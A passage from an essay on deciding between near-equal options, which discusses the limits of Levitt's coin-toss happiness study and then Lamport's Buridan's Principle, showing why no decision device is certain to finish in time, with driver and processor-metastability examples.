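The happiness estimate of 2.15 points is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points, is very imprecise and too large to believe. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did. Any direct effect would be divided by 0.112, so if being told to change cheered people up by just 0.1 points, the estimate would rise by about 0.9 points.

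The participants were also far from typical. They tended to be young, male, highly educated and fond of Levitt's work, and they were willing to consult a coin about important decisions, including their marriages. Many never answered the later surveys, and those who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer. Levitt estimates that, for important decisions, this difference in response rates accounts for a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour after two months and 25 to 30 percent after six. The friends' reports of happiness broadly agreed with the participants' own, but there were too few of them to check the 2.15-point estimate. Levitt calls the results "merely suggestive".

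Happiness is also not the same as utility. Someone may be right to stay in a job they dislike because it pays for their children's education. Decisions of this size can also change what a person wants. A person who is happier six months after leaving a marriage may be judging the decision by values they did not have when they made it. Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that standard decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small decisions and large, self-transforming ones need separate treatment.

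In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release, Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you cannot decide. This is reasonable advice for someone who has agonised for months about leaving a job, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule. Less important changes did not make people happier, and the rule does not help a buyer choose between two new suppliers. A more cautious lesson is to avoid using the status quo as a tie-breaker for important personal decisions. If change is worth two points on average, always staying gives up the whole gain, while a coin toss gives up half.

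### Why no method is certain to finish in time

Even an agent that is willing to pick may fail to do so in time. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass starves halfway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser explain why it doesn't need such a reason. But Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues from physics, not from a lack of reasons, that the ass may still starve.

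Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and lets the ass start at some point x between them. The argument has three steps:

1. If the ass starts at 0, it stays there and eats, and if it starts at 1, it stays there and eats.
2. The ass is a physical system, so its position after any given time depends continuously on x. A small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it ends up.
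3. A quantity that changes continuously from 0 to 1 must pass through every value between them. For any time limit, there are therefore some starting points from which the ass has not yet reached either bale.

The same reasoning applies to any device that must make a discrete choice, such as left or right, from an input that varies continuously. No such device is certain to finish within a fixed time. Most inputs lead to a quick choice, and the range of inputs for which the device doesn't finish in time shrinks as the limit grows but never disappears.

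A driver at a railway crossing without a gate faces this problem. The driver will cross if he arrives long before the train and wait if he arrives after it. For a small range of arrival times in between, he starts to cross, hesitates and is still on the track when the train comes, though either crossing promptly or waiting would have been safe.

A timer does not solve the problem. Suppose the driver resolves to wait if still undecided after three seconds. The driver then has to judge whether they are still undecided, and someone whose foot is already easing off the brake is somewhere in between. That judgment is another discrete choice from a continuous input, so it can also take too long.

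Resolving to toss a coin when undecided fails for the same reason. Randomness in general doesn't help either. Small vibrations will knock a ball off a knife edge, but they are just as likely to push a falling ball back towards it. Randomness therefore prevents anyone from deliberately keeping the ass undecided, but the ass can still end up undecided by chance. The coin is a physical object too, and a very small range of tosses will leave it standing on its edge or still spinning at the deadline.

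A driver who always waits escapes the problem because the action no longer depends on when they arrive, but this driver would also wait for a train that was an hour away.

The argument depends on continuity, which no experiment can establish exactly. Lamport argues that deciding by a quantum measurement with only two possible results, such as an electron's spin, would not avoid the problem, because the electron could still pass between the device's two detectors. He believes the principle is a law of nature but does not claim to have proved it for every physical system.

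Computer engineers met the problem when they designed processors that respond to signals from other devices. A processor has to decide whether a signal has arrived before carrying out its next instruction. If the signal arrives at the wrong moment, the circuit may stay for a while at 2.5 volts, halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. Some parts of the machine treat this as a 0 and others as a 1. It hardly matters whether the processor responds now or one instruction later, so this is a case of picking, and the machine fails only because it has not picked. According to Lamport, the problem went unrecognised for years because engineers did not believe their circuits could produce a value between 0 and 1.

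Engineers now deal with it by giving the circuit more time. The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If that chance halves every tenth of a nanosecond, waiting five more nanoseconds makes it about a quadrillion times smaller. A processor can get this extra time by deciding whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the next one. The processor could also wait for as long as the decision takes, which is usually a very short time, but most computers run on a regular clock and cannot wait.

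People seldom notice the problem because they usually have plenty of time. In a note on the history of his paper, Lamport recalls a psychologist whose formula for decision times went to infinity at an exact tie. The curve the psychologist drew through the data stayed finite, and the psychologist's paper never mentioned the difference.

A buyer with a month to sign a contract will almost certainly not hesitate until it is too late, but one who starts choosing a minute before the offers expire might. The best precaution is to make hesitation less harmful. Lamport's example is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who can slow down and stop if unsure which side to pass. The driver may sit there for a while but will not hit the tree. A buyer can similarly limit the harm of a delay by keeping a few weeks' stock of parts.
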